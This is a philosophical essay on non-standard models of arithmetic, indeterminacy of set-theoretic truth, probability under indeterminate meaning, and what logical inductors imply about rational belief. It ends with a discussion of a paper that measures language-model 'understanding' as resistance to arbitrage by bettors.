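The usual remedy for arithmetic is to replace PA's induction axioms with a single *second-order* axiom that covers every collection of numbers, whether or not a formula defines it. Under this axiom, any collection that contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every number. The ordinary numbers form such a collection, so there are no other numbers.

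Yudkowsky's dialogue explains the difference by imagining someone who answers yes or no to each number. If the second-order induction axiom is true, anyone who says yes to 0 and to the successor of every number that got a yes must say yes to every number, even if they answer at random. PA's axioms guarantee this only when the answers follow a rule that a formula can express.

Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that all models of the second-order axioms have the same structure. Logicians call such axioms *categorical*. But the proof assumes that "every collection" means literally every collection, as Speitel (2024) explains in *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy*. On a weaker interpretation, named after Leon Henkin, the phrase covers only some collections. For example, we can take a non-standard model of PA and count only the collections that formulas of arithmetic define. The second-order axiom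 is then true, even though the model still contains the extra numbers. Putnam objects that nothing in how people use the axiom rules out the weaker interpretation, so anyone who relies on Dedekind's theorem would have to credit the mind with a special power to grasp "all collections".

A reasoner that learns from proofs cannot learn everything that follows from the second-order axioms on their full interpretation, because no program can list it all. A program that applies fixed rules of proof to these axioms proves more than PA does, including PA's consistency, but Gödel's theorem applies to it too, so it leaves other sentences of arithmetic undecided.

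A smaller addition would also exclude the extra numbers. We could add a phrase for "only finitely many" to the language, and the axiom that every number has only finitely many numbers below it. An extra number violates this axiom because all the ordinary numbers are below it. A sceptic will ask what fixes the meaning of "finitely many", because in some models of set theory a collection with a non-standard number of members counts as finite. Speitel thinks the rules for using a phrase may allow only one interpretation even if they don't generate every truth that contains it. If so, people could learn what "finitely many" means from rules, without any special power.

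### Addition that a program can carry out

Another reply starts from the fact that people learn addition as a procedure. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that addition in a non-standard model is never computable. To outline the proof, suppose we label the objects of such a model with ordinary numbers, and a program takes the labels of two objects and returns the label of their sum. This leads to a contradiction as follows.

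1. PA proves that for every n there is a number d with a special pattern of divisors. For each k below n, the kth prime divides d exactly when the kth program outputs 1 within n steps. (To get d, multiply the right primes together.)

2. In a non-standard model we can take n to be an extra number. The resulting d covers every ordinary k. If the kth program really outputs 1, the kth prime divides d, and if the program outputs 0 instead, the prime doesn't divide d.

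3. A program that could add in this model could also test whether 3 divides d. It would search for an object q such that d is q + q + q, or that sum plus 1, or that sum plus 2. The same method works for every ordinary prime.

4. These tests would give a yes or no for every program, and the answer would be right whenever the program outputs 1 or 0. No program can do this, because we could write one that runs the test on itself and then outputs the opposite.

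So if the intended model is one in which a program can add, it must have the structure of the ordinary numbers. Maia (2019), in *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic*, reports that critics find this argument circular. A program computes a sum if it stops after finitely many steps, and explaining "finitely many" takes us back to the ordinary numbers. Someone with a non-standard interpretation would be content with a program that stopped after c steps. Putnam makes a similar point, crediting it to Wittgenstein. Talk about what an ideal machine could compute is already part of mathematics, so it can't fix the interpretation of mathematics. (A real machine will only ever add finitely many pairs of numbers.)

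Maia raises a different objection. In a logic that tolerates contradictions, PA has finite models. A program can easily compute addition in these models, so an advocate of Tennenbaum's argument would need another reason to exclude them.

### Whether the doubt can be stated

Gaifman (2004), in *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective*, thinks this kind of scepticism defeats itself. The sceptic constructs a non-standard model and asks what makes "the natural numbers" refer to the standard one instead. But the sceptic can't describe the constructed model as non-standard without distinguishing it from the standard one, which requires already being able to refer to both. Gaifman accepts that someone might doubt the standard model for other reasons, such as a general suspicion of infinite totalities, but he thinks non-standard models don't add to those reasons.

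This is a good reply to a sceptic who claims to know which model is which. It doesn't explain how people became able to refer to the standard numbers, and Gaifman agrees that the philosophy of mathematics still needs an account of mathematical knowledge.

Putnam's own solution, in *Models and Reality*, is to reject the question, because he thinks it is a mistake to imagine that a language could still lack an interpretation once its use is completely specified. He proposes that understanding a mathematical sentence means knowing how to verify it. Someone who understands "nobody can list the real numbers" knows what would count as proving it, and needs no prior grasp of a model.

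### Why sets are harder than numbers

Skolem discovered unintended models of both arithmetic and set theory and, as Gaifman points out, drew opposite lessons from the two cases. Skolem already doubted that there were infinite sets too large to list, and the small models of set theory fit that doubt. In arithmetic, he took the ordinary numbers for granted and concluded that the axioms had failed to describe them.

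Gaifman explains why the two cases differ. The standard numbers are the smallest model of arithmetic, and every other model begins with a copy of them. A non-standard model therefore goes wrong by containing too much, and a new predicate can expose the excess by holding of 0 and its successors but not of everything. So Gaifman treats induction as an open-ended commitment, which covers any predicate that anyone may introduce in any language, as long as it isn't vague. (Vague predicates cause trouble. Zero is a small number, and adding 1 to a small number seems to leave it small, but a billion isn't small.)

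The collection of all sets of whole numbers has to be as large as possible, so a model of set theory can go wrong by leaving some of them out. New predicates help less here, because although each one may define a missing set, there is no guarantee that any stage of adding them will be the last. The most comprehensive construction of this kind is Gödel's, which continues even after infinitely many stages and adds at each stage the sets that formulas can define from the earlier ones. These are called the *constructible* sets, and many set theorists believe that they leave out most sets of whole numbers.

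### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Whether it is true depends on which sets exist. It is true if every set is constructible, and Gödel used this fact to show that the standard axioms can't refute it unless they are inconsistent. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented *forcing*, a way of adding carefully chosen sets to a model of set theory, and used it to show that the axioms can't prove the hypothesis either.

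Some set theorists conclude that the continuum hypothesis has no single truth value. Joel David Hamkins defends a *multiverse* view, which holds that there are many universes of sets and that none of them is the real one. Forcing can extend any universe to one where the hypothesis is true and to another where it is false. On this view, mathematicians have already answered the continuum problem, because they know in detail how the hypothesis's truth value varies across universes.

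Gödel held the opposite view, that there is one universe of sets, that the hypothesis is either true or false in it, and that new axioms may one day become evident and settle the question. A defender of this view can appeal to second-order logic. If "every collection" has its full meaning, the second-order axioms of set theory leave only one possible answer to the continuum problem, although nobody knows which. The disagreement is then about the phrase "every collection", which the other side thinks has no single meaning. Gaifman regards it as an open question whether new axioms could pick out one concept of set.

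Putnam argues that observation can't settle such questions. We can code all the measurements that anyone will ever make as one real number. According to Putnam, there is then a model of set theory that contains this number, has only ordinary whole numbers, and makes every set constructible. The continuum hypothesis is true in that model, which fits all the evidence. Gaifman found a mistake in the proof, which applies the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem to the universe of constructible sets even though that universe is too large to be a set. An extra assumption, such as the existence of a certain very large infinite set, repairs the proof. Gaifman mainly objects that the argument doesn't refute belief in one true universe of sets, since people who hold that belief never denied that other models exist.

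### Three readings of a probability

Suppose a set theorist says that the continuum hypothesis is 40% likely. If the hypothesis has a definite truth value, as Gödel believed, this can be an ordinary opinion about an unknown fact. If several interpretations of "set" are equally admissible, we need another explanation of what the 40% means.

The probability might be a share of the admissible models. The set theorist spreads a total weight of 1 over them, and the models where the hypothesis is true receive 0.4. The negation of the hypothesis then gets 0.6, and the usual rules of probability hold, as they do for weights on completions. But it is unclear what the weights measure. No random process picks one of the models, and we can't simply count them because there are infinitely many. Even a person who learned everything about every model would have no reason to move from 0.4 to 0 or 1, whereas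 a person who learned everything about pi would stop giving a digit a probability of one in ten.

The 40% might instead be the set theorist's confidence that the hypothesis is true on every admissible interpretation. Hartry Field develops this idea in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), mainly for vague words such as "rich". Field starts with an ordinary probability P and adds "it is determinate that" to the language. The degree of belief in a sentence A is then

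Q(A) = P(it is determinate that A)

For example, let P give these probabilities to the three possible cases:

| Status of the continuum hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|
| True on every admissible interpretation | 0.4 |
| False on every admissible interpretation | 0.1 |
| True on some and false on others | 0.5 |

The degree of belief in the hypothesis is 0.4, and in its negation 0.1. The remaining 0.5 is the probability that the question has no determinate answer. "The hypothesis is true or it is not" still gets 1, because it holds on every interpretation. In *LEM and determinate truth value*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Field (1998) argued that one can deny that every sentence is true or false and still accept every sentence of the form "A or not A".

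Field's theory treats indeterminacy differently from ignorance. Take the two square roots of −1, i and −i. No mathematical sentence that is true of one is false of the other. Suppose an isolated community discovers the same two numbers and writes them as / and \\. No fact could settle whether their / is our i. On Field's account, someone who realises this should have a degree of belief of 0 in "/ is i" and 0 in "/ is −i", while being certain that / is one or the other. By contrast, someone who doesn't know whether some remote binary digit of pi is 0 or 1 would give each possibility one half.

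A logical inductor can't converge to prices like these, because the limiting prices of a sentence and its negation add up to a dollar. To express Field's attitude, it would need to price a separate sentence, "the hypothesis is true on every admissible interpretation".

Other philosophers have given different rules for sentences that lack a determinate truth value. Robbie Williams compares two of them in the blog post *Paracompleteness and credences in contradictions* (2008). One gives up the law "A or not A", following Field's later work. The other treats an indeterminate sentence as half true and assigns it a degree of belief of 1/2. For someone certain that A is indeterminate, the options are as follows.

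| Rule | A | not A | A or not A | A and not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models, evenly split | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Field's rule of 2000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Giving up "A or not A" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-truth | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Williams rejects the half-truth rule because a person who follows it is as confident of a contradiction as of heads on a fair coin (last column).

Even the basic principles here are disputed. *Indeterminacy and Triviality* defends the principle that, roughly, nobody should be certain of a sentence without being certain that it is determinately true. Field's rule satisfies this principle. The paper then shows that the principle leads to a puzzle when combined with very few further assumptions.

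Finally, the 40% might measure how willing the set theorist is to adopt the hypothesis as an axiom. Putnam imagines extraterrestrial mathematicians who reject the axiom of choice, perhaps because they dislike the Banach–Tarski theorem. He thinks it would be wrong to say they had made a mistake. They would have something like a different convention, though not an arbitrary one, since an axiom can be justified by being natural and by leading to good mathematics.

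Willingness to adopt an axiom doesn't have to follow the rules of probability. A cautious mathematician may be unwilling to adopt either the continuum hypothesis or its negation, and another may be willing to use each in a different project. Willingness can also differ from belief. According to Putnam, Gödel briefly considered adopting "every set is constructible" as a stipulation about what "set" means, but later held that it was false. A forecast that mathematicians will adopt an axiom by 2050 is different from both, because it is an ordinary prediction about people, and a bet on it can pay out.

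### Treating the meaning as unknown

A reasoner may also think that a statement has one correct meaning without knowing which. Bjorndahl (2025), in *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*, represents this by letting the meaning vary between possible worlds. In standard models, a statement corresponds to a fixed set of worlds, those where it is true. In Bjorndahl's logic, each world has its own set, which is the statement's correct interpretation there. The statement is true at a world if that world's set includes the world itself.

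In Bjorndahl's example, a friend looks at a fair coin that you can't see and says "Heads". You think there is a 60% chance that the friend reports accurately, a 20% chance that they always say "heads" and a 20% chance that they always say "tails". The report means that the coin landed heads if the friend is accurate, but gives no information about the coin if the friend always says "heads".

Three cases fit what you heard. Before the report, there was a 30% chance that the coin landed heads and the friend was accurate, a 10% chance that it landed heads and the friend always says "heads", and a 10% chance that it landed tails and the friend always says "heads". Ordinary conditioning therefore gives heads a probability of 0.4/0.5, or 4/5. We can also ask how likely it is that the report, correctly interpreted, guarantees heads, which Bjorndahl calls the evidentially supported belief in heads.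 The report guarantees heads only if the friend is accurate, so this belief is 0.3/0.5, or 3/5. The supported belief in tails is 0, because the report doesn't guarantee tails on any interpretation. The supported beliefs in heads and tails therefore add up to only 3/5.

Field's degrees of belief can fall short of 1 in the same way as Bjorndahl's, and both obey the laws of Dempster–Shafer belief functions. Field's fall short because the question may have no answer, whereas Bjorndahl's fall short because the evidence may not bear on which way the coin landed, though it has certainly landed one way or the other.

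Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance that their textbook uses "set" to mean "constructible set", which would make the continuum hypothesis true. If the book means something wider, the student gives the hypothesis a 25% chance. The student's probability that the hypothesis is true in the book's sense is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.4, and the probability that it is false is 0.6. These add up to 1 because the student assumes that the book has one correct interpretation, on which the hypothesis is either true or false. Uncertainty about meaning alone is therefore no reason to give up the usual rules of probability.

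### Doing without the quantifiers

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem limits how far axioms can determine very large infinite structures, but it does not remove quantifiers from sentences. Even in a model whose elements we can list, a sentence with ten alternating quantifiers still appears to be about infinitely many numbers at each quantifier. For the purposes of proof, however, we can remove the quantifiers by translating the sentences of PA, or of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, into a language that has only letters joined by "not", "and" and "or".

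The translation uses one letter for each pair of sentences A and B. The letter stands for a guess about a program that assumes A, searches for a proof or a refutation of B, and reports which it finds first. If the program reports a proof, we add the letter as an axiom, and if it reports a refutation, we add the letter's negation. If it searches forever, we add nothing, so the letter may be true or false.

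We translate the sentences of PA by going through them as in Feferman's construction of a completion. For each sentence, we look up the letter that pairs it with the decisions already made. Every assignment of true or false to the letters that satisfies the axioms about letters therefore produces a completion of PA, and every completion arises this way. The translation of a sentence is a very long combination of letters that covers all possible earlier decisions. It follows from the axioms about letters exactly when PA proves the original sentence, and the same is true of combinations such as "A or B".

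One might conclude that sentences of arithmetic don't need to refer to infinite structures, because guesses about programs would do just as well. Logical induction gives this view some support, because its worlds treat a quantified sentence as a single unit.

But the translation preserves only what is provable. A program can carry it out without making any of the guesses, but no program can make all of them consistently, because the result would be a completion of PA, which no program can produce. The description of the letters also relies on the distinction between a search that ends and one that goes on forever. A search ends if it stops after some ordinary number of steps, so anyone who doubts that "ordinary number" has a definite meaning should also doubt that it is definite which letters are axioms. And someone who thinks that the twin prime conjecture is about the ordinary numbers will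 say that only one completion gets all of arithmetic right, but the axioms about letters do not distinguish that completion from the others.

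## Whether rational belief requires an interpretation

A logical inductor has a price for every sentence of arithmetic, yet nothing in its construction determines which completion of PA is the right one, or whether any of them is. This suggests an argument that rational belief about mathematics needs no account of what the sentences mean:

1. The logical induction criterion involves only sentences, a growing list of published sentences, prices, and programs that trade at those prices.
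2. Some market satisfies the criterion for every deductive process, whether or not the published sentences describe an intended model.
3. Any market that satisfies it over a consistent theory has most of the properties that people have wanted rational beliefs to have.
4. Rational belief therefore requires no interpretation.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. When they introduce their notation, they assume the sentences can be read as claims about objects such as numbers or programs. But their proof that logical inductors exist doesn't use that assumption.

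The existence theorem even covers processes that contradict themselves. Suppose a process publishes A on day 5 and "not A" on day 6. From day 6 on, no world is plausible, so only the first five days count towards a trader's possible winnings, which are limited because the trader's orders are finite. No trader can therefore exploit the market, whatever its prices are, and even a market that charges three cents for every sentence forever is a logical inductor. To get theorems about reasonable beliefs, Garrabrant and colleagues have to assume that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's completeness theorem, consistent axioms have a model, but the assumption doesn't single one out.

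The third premise rests on a list of seventeen requirements that Garrabrant and colleagues collected from earlier writers. They designed their algorithm to meet two of them, computability and safety from efficient bookmakers, and proved that it also meets ten more. Where the informal requirements say "true", the theorems often say "provable". The calibration theorem, for example, counts a sentence as 1 if it is provable from the axioms and as 0 otherwise. Of the remaining five requirements, two are unclear and the algorithm does not meet three: efficiency, the ability to focus on questions that matter for a decision, and Gaifman's requirement that checking more and more cases of a general law should lead to certainty.

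The word "most" in the third premise makes it easy to miss that Gaifman's requirement is not met. That requirement is the only one on the list that ties claims about every number to claims about particular numbers, so its failure is the one that matters to someone who believes in an intended model. A defender of the argument can answer that no computable procedure meets the requirement while also becoming coherent in the limit, and that it is odd to call a reasoner irrational for not doing the impossible. Even if the premises are true, the conclusion does not yet follow, because Garrabrant and colleagues say only that their criterion captures a portion of good reasoning, and the rest might still need an interpretation.

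### Who could accept the conclusion

Suppose a reasoner gives the sentence "PA is consistent" a probability of one half. Philosophers disagree about what such a belief is about.

*Realists* hold that numbers have their properties whether or not anyone proves anything about them. Gödel and G. H. Hardy were realists. On this view, an unproved mathematical statement is already true or false, and its probability expresses an opinion about which. A realist can admire logical inductors and still object that the argument leaves out what makes a belief right or wrong.

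*Formalists* treat mathematics, or much of it, as work with symbols according to rules. David Hilbert thought that a statement such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 has content, because anyone can check it with strokes on paper. He regarded statements about infinite totalities as "ideal" additions, like the points at infinity where parallel lines meet in some versions of geometry, and asked only for a proof that they never lead to a contradiction. Haskell Curry went further, describing mathematics as the science of formal systems. On his view, calling a theorem true means that the rules of some system yield it, and whether that system is worth using is a separate, practical question.

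Curry's view fits logical induction less well than one might expect. If PA is consistent, its rules don't yield "PA is consistent", and as far as anyone can tell they don't yield the negation either. Someone whose beliefs are about what the rules yield should therefore give both sentences a probability near 0. But a logical inductor's limiting prices for the two add up to a dollar. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that a market that paid only when a proof appeared would be predicting provability, which a logical inductor doesn't do. A formalist needs some other explanation of the price of an independent sentence. Perhaps the price only prevents traders from making the profit they could make if the two prices stayed below a dollar in total.

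According to Gaifman, Wittgenstein thought mathematicians make rules rather than discover facts. If someone counts twelve boxes of a dozen eggs and gets 143, we say that they miscounted or that an egg is missing, and we don't treat the count as evidence about 12 × 12. On this view, "12 × 12 = 144" is a rule for judging counts, and each new proof adds a rule. Nobody has yet made the rule that would settle an open conjecture, so a probability for the conjecture looks like a forecast of which rule people will adopt. That is hard to believe about the googolth digit of pi, because the rules we already have for calculating it seem to leave us no choice about the answer.

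Inferentialism probably offers the argument its best support. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), explains the meaning of a sentence by its place in reasoning: what entitles someone to assert it, what else it commits them to, and what it rules out. Field's conceptual roles are a related idea, stated in degrees of belief. For an inferentialist, an inductor's sentences have meaning because the prices connect them with one another, so nobody has to add a model. The conclusion then becomes that rational belief needs no interpretation beyond the rules of inference.

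### Worlds that respect "not", "and" and "or"

Premise 1 omits that a trader's winnings are calculated only in worlds that obey the truth tables for "not", "and" and "or". Without the truth tables, a share of A and a share of "not A" might together be worth nothing, or two dollars, so a trader who sold both at 60 cents could not count on a profit. The criterion therefore has a semantics, although a small one.

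A formalist can calculate the same winnings from proofs. Suppose a share pays $1 if its sentence is accepted, and a trader has paid 50 cents in total for one share of A and one of B. The process has published "A or B". We list the four ways of accepting or rejecting A and B, then cross out any that the published sentences refute by the rules of propositional logic. This eliminates only "reject both". The three remaining cases pay $2, $1 and $1, so the trader is ahead by at least 50 cents. This method always agrees with the one that uses worlds, because the propositional rules prove exactly what the truth tables support.

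It still assumes that whoever rejects A accepts "not A". Rudolf Carnap noticed in 1943 that the usual rules of proof don't force this. In a version of his example that uses PA, a sentence is good if PA proves it and bad if it doesn't. The rules of inference never lead from good sentences to a bad one. But if A is independent of PA, both A and "not A" are bad, while "A or not A" is good. If tickets paid a dollar on good sentences and nothing on bad ones, tickets on A and "not A" would be worthless, but a ticket on "A or not A" would pay a dollar.

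Inferentialists can exclude these labels by adding rules for rejecting sentences to the rules for accepting them. One such rule is that anyone who rejects A must accept "not A". The rule concerns how people treat sentences and doesn't mention truth, so I count this as a fair reply. But inferentialists who give it concede that a list of theorems can't determine the payoffs without a further decision about how the bets work.

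People also can't adopt just any rules they like. Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" in 1960 to make this point. Its rules allow one to infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", so anyone who accepts both can infer anything from anything. If a deductive process output the corresponding axioms, its lists would soon become inconsistent, and every market would satisfy the criterion. Nuel Belnap answered that the rules for a new word must not allow new inferences between sentences that don't contain it, which is also a restriction on proofs rather than on truth.

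### Finite days and finite proofs

The definition of a logical inductor also relies on numbers, since it involves an infinite sequence of days, finite lists and polynomial time limits. Any doubt about what "every whole number" refers to therefore also applies to "every day" in that definition.

This doubt can change whether a market counts as a logical inductor. Suppose a market prices every sentence at 50 cents forever while the process publishes the theorems of PA. The market is not a logical inductor, because a trader can keep buying "1 + 1 = 2". But PA can't prove that. If PA were inconsistent, the published lists would contradict themselves from some day on, and every market would satisfy the criterion. PA can prove this conditional, because the argument needs only finite lists and sums. So if PA proved that some market fails the criterion, it would also prove its own consistency, which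 Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. In a non-standard model where "PA is inconsistent" is true, the contradiction appears on a day later than all the ordinary days, and the 50-cent market satisfies the criterion.

The theorems about programs and self-knowledge depend on the ordinary numbers in another way. For these, Garrabrant and colleagues require the axioms to *represent* computable functions, which means that f(n) = y exactly when the axioms prove the corresponding sentence. The first half of that condition, f(n) = y, is about what a program actually outputs. They also have to define the value of an uncertain quantity indirectly, using the ordinary numbers that are at or below it in a given world, because the quantity has a non-standard value in some worlds.

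A formalist can reply that all this concerns the person describing the reasoner. An astronomer uses numbers to describe a planet's orbit, but the planet doesn't need to understand them. Similarly, an inductor's program manipulates symbols and sets prices, whatever its designers mean by "every day". This is a good defence of the claim that a machine can have orderly prices without knowing about models, but a weaker defence of the claim that the prices are rational, because "rational" here means satisfying the criterion, and stating the criterion requires numbers.

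Hilbert's formalism allowed meaningful talk about finite strings of symbols, but the criterion goes beyond that. It requires that, for every efficient trader, either the possible losses exceed every limit or there is a limit that the possible gains never exceed on any day. No finite calculation could confirm or refute such a statement. Curry could treat the existence theorem as a string derived by the rules of some system, and point to its finite proof. But anyone who builds an inductor would like to know that its prices will in fact settle down, and on Curry's account they know only that a sentence to that effect can be derived.

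### An inductor with a false axiom

If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" can't produce a contradiction. Logical inductors therefore exist for the enlarged theory as well. Conditioning an ordinary inductor over PA on the false axiom produces such an inductor, and it satisfies the logical induction criterion as fully as the original.

This inductor becomes certain that a program searching for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA will stop. Like an inductor over plain PA, it still comes to expect that the search won't stop within any period a program could specify. Its axioms include those of PA, so they also prove their own inconsistency, and the inductor becomes certain of this too. Yet by a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, it also comes to expect that no proof from these axioms, up to any length a program could specify, will reach a contradiction.

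Suppose the inductor pays 99 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the search stops. The seller keeps the 99 cents and never has to pay out. But the seller doesn't exploit the market, because once the process has published the false axiom, the seller owes a dollar in every plausible world. An inductor over plain PA that settles on 30 cents loses 30 cents a ticket in the same way, so the two differ only in degree.

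The case bears out Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's complaint that logical induction gives no reason to trust one theory over another. They think this matters for designing intelligent agents, which should be able to reflect beyond the limits of a particular theory.

Curry would answer that choosing a theory is a separate question from what the theory proves. Nobody has any use for an axiom implying that PA is inconsistent if no proof of a contradiction will ever be found. This is sensible, but the claim that no such proof will be found is itself a prediction that PA is consistent, and the formalist still has to explain why anyone should be confident of it.

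Hilbert's demand for consistency doesn't exclude the false axiom. If a consistent theory contains basic arithmetic and proves that every number has some checkable property, then every number does have it, since the theory could verify any exception and would then contradict itself. The enlarged theory is consistent, so it makes no mistakes of this kind. Its mistakes are claims that a number with some property exists. In 1931 Gödel used a stricter condition, *ω-consistency*, which forbids a theory to prove "some number has F" while refuting F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. The enlarged theory violates it. A formalist is entitled to use this condition because it is stated only in terms of proofs, although the "and so on" has to cover exactly the ordinary numbers. Some ω-consistent theories still prove falsehoods of a more complicated form.

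A formalist might also say that theories are never finished. *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs* (Pavlovic and Pavlovic, 2023) reports that Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a method of extending incomplete theories to complete ones without contradiction. Hilbert did not accept that Gödel's construction answered the question, and Gödel later agreed, because mathematicians can keep adding axioms, much as scientists extend their theories. But avoiding contradiction is a poor guide to which axiom to add. If PA is consistent, then adding "PA is inconsistent" produces no contradiction, but the consistency of PA doesn't by itself guarantee the same for "PA is consistent". Pavlovic and Pavlovic describe the aim as proving more and more *true* statements, which assumes a way to tell true statements from false ones.

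An inferentialist can deny that the inductor believes anything false. The inductor accepts "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1" and rejects every instance, so perhaps it means something different by "number" than other people do, and has a true belief about a different structure. But it shares all of PA's axioms and every rule of logic with an ordinary inductor. If one extra axiom is enough to change the meaning of "number", then two mathematicians who seem to disagree about a conjecture may only mean different things by their words.

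### Beliefs that someone acts on

The actual answer to a calculation matters to anyone who acts on a belief about it. Bloom and Demski observe that someone betting on a digit of pi could become certain of it with a finite amount of computing power. The calculation has one result, which determines who pays, so in this case at least, sentences about the digit seem to need their ordinary interpretation.

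Formalists can accept this and claim it as a success for proofs. Every consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, including the one with the false axiom, gives the right result for every finished calculation. A reasoner who follows the published proofs will therefore settle bets on digits correctly without choosing a model. Brandom can also reply, because he follows Wilfrid Sellars in counting observation and action among the moves that give sentences their meaning. On this view, reading a digit off a screen and paying the winner are both part of what a sentence about that digit means.

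Decisions that depend on whether a program ever stops are harder. Suppose an agent can have $100 today, or $1,000 on the day the search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA ends. An agent that doesn't mind waiting and has come to believe the false axiom will value the second offer at nearly $1,000, so it will turn down the $100 and never receive anything. An agent that cares only about the next million years should take the $100, provided it has already learned not to expect a proof that soon. The formalist can therefore say that nobody with a limited future needs more than finite calculations. The realist will say that the patient agent made a mistake about numbers.

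Pallavi Sudhir's 2022 post *Meaningful things are those the universe possesses a semantics for* ties meaning to what the world can settle and treats truth as a relation between two reasoners. Bob calls one of Alice's beliefs true if he believes his own translation of it. To ask whether Bob is right, we need a third reasoner, and so on. Observation is supposed to stop this regress. A small program that can run a larger one and use its outputs can count the larger one as part of itself. People can likewise rely on calculations the universe carries out, as though they had an axiom that whatever they observe is valid. On this view, we can imagine a theory too strong for us to reason with, but we can't believe it. Pallavi Sudhir describes the idea as far from a formalized solution.

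If a claim is meaningful only when the universe can settle it, then either physical processes can do more than computers, or some claims that a program runs forever are meaningless. This is because no computer can determine, for every program, whether it stops, but the universe would have to be able to if all such claims were meaningful. Most people would find it hard to accept that a claim about something as definite as a program could be meaningless.

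In another forum comment, Pallavi Sudhir says that the logical positivists allowed metaphysical pictures but treated them as a "gauge", a choice of description that makes no physical difference. A positivist could say this about PA's consistency, since an inductor with the false axiom and one with the true axiom agree on every finished calculation. In later work, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh are more generous to such sentences. They point out that science and everyday life use many sentences that fail philosophers' usual test of falsifiability, and their verification games let people bet on them.

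### A definition of understanding for language models

If meaning is inferential role, a system that gets the inferences right should count as understanding the words. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, turns this into a definition of understanding for language models, drawing on Brandom and Dutch books. Given a set of inference rules and several ways of asking a question, a model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader who bets against its probabilities on at most k logically related claims can guarantee a profit above ε per dollar staked.

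For example, suppose a model gives "Lyon is larger than Nice" a probability of 70% and its negation 50%. A trader can sell half a share of each for a total of 60 cents and later pay out 50 cents whichever is true, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. When k is 2, the trader can use a claim and its negation, or one claim in two wordings. When k is 3, the trader can also use "and", or a chain such as "A is larger than B, B is larger than C, so A is larger than C". A program can check coherence quickly for any fixed k. Checking all combinations at once is NP-complete, so no known program can do it in polynomial time. Dragonevskiy concludes that any limited agent understands only by degrees.

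Ordinary training can itself cause incoherence. Suppose a body of text is by two authors who disagree about a claim and differ in style, so that the style identifies the author 70% of the time. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 70% when a question is in one style and 30% when it is in the other. Both probabilities are correct as predictions of the text, but the person asking can choose the style. If a share pays $1 when the claim is true, that person can buy it from the predictor at 30 cents and sell it back at 70.

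Dragonevskiy first tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 600 groups of claims. The plan was to give up if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model, and it was, with a highest median of 0.024. In a later analysis of the same data, guaranteed profits were larger when the same judgement was requested in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. These profits averaged 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest. The largest model was coherent about capital cities, but its median for the heights of mountains was 0.43 out of a possible 0.5.

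Dragonevskiy says that this model understands "capital of" and fails to understand "higher than". That seems too quick, because the model was coherent about which of two people was older, and its trouble was with facts it didn't know for sure. A person can understand "higher than" perfectly well without knowing which of two mountains is higher. (Such a person ought to say 50% either way, of course, and the model didn't.)

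The next experiments trained the smallest model. Some runs used only questions with known answers. Others added a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible trader. Later runs also penalised probabilities that were far from the truth on the claims used for betting.

| Training | Runs | Profit from negation (median) | Profit from two formats (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
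| Answers only | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% |
| Answers and trader | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Answers only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Answers, trader and truth penalty | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

With the trader alone, two of the four runs became coherent by giving probabilities that no longer tracked the truth, and their answers to questions about chains of comparisons fell to chance. Models could collapse either by giving everything a probability of about 50% or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. The truth penalty largely fixed this, but it was not enough by itself. In a further comparison, the penalty without the trader left the profit from two formats at 0.137.

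Some results favour the inferentialist. Training used only pairs of claims, yet the model also became more coherent about chains of three, with the average profit falling from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015. A second model, Phi-3.5, was trained with one wording of "not" and tested on another. The median profit on the new wording was 0.005, against 0.126 without the trader. This is roughly what one would expect if training had changed the role of the words and not just the reaction to certain phrases, although the profit on the familiar wording was even lower.

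The definition is too weak as an account of understanding. A model that answers 50% to everything gets a perfect score, and Dragonevskiy acknowledges that a coherent believer in a flat Earth does too. The 7-billion-parameter model answered almost everything with near certainty in the first test, so its low scores may show little more than consistent overconfidence. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence isn't sufficient for knowledge, and says that readers who think understanding includes a connection with the world should take the title to refer only to the inferential part of understanding.

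A supply of correct answers rescued the collapsed runs. The deductive process likewise supplies answers to a logical inductor, which can't price everything at 50 cents because traders would buy up the theorems. Brandom could count such answers as observations, and so as part of the words' inferential role. But an inductor can avoid exploitation by traders even when the answers are wrong. An inductor over the false axiom satisfies the criterion as well as any other. Similarly, a language model trained on a flat-earther's answers could become as coherent as one trained on an astronomer's.
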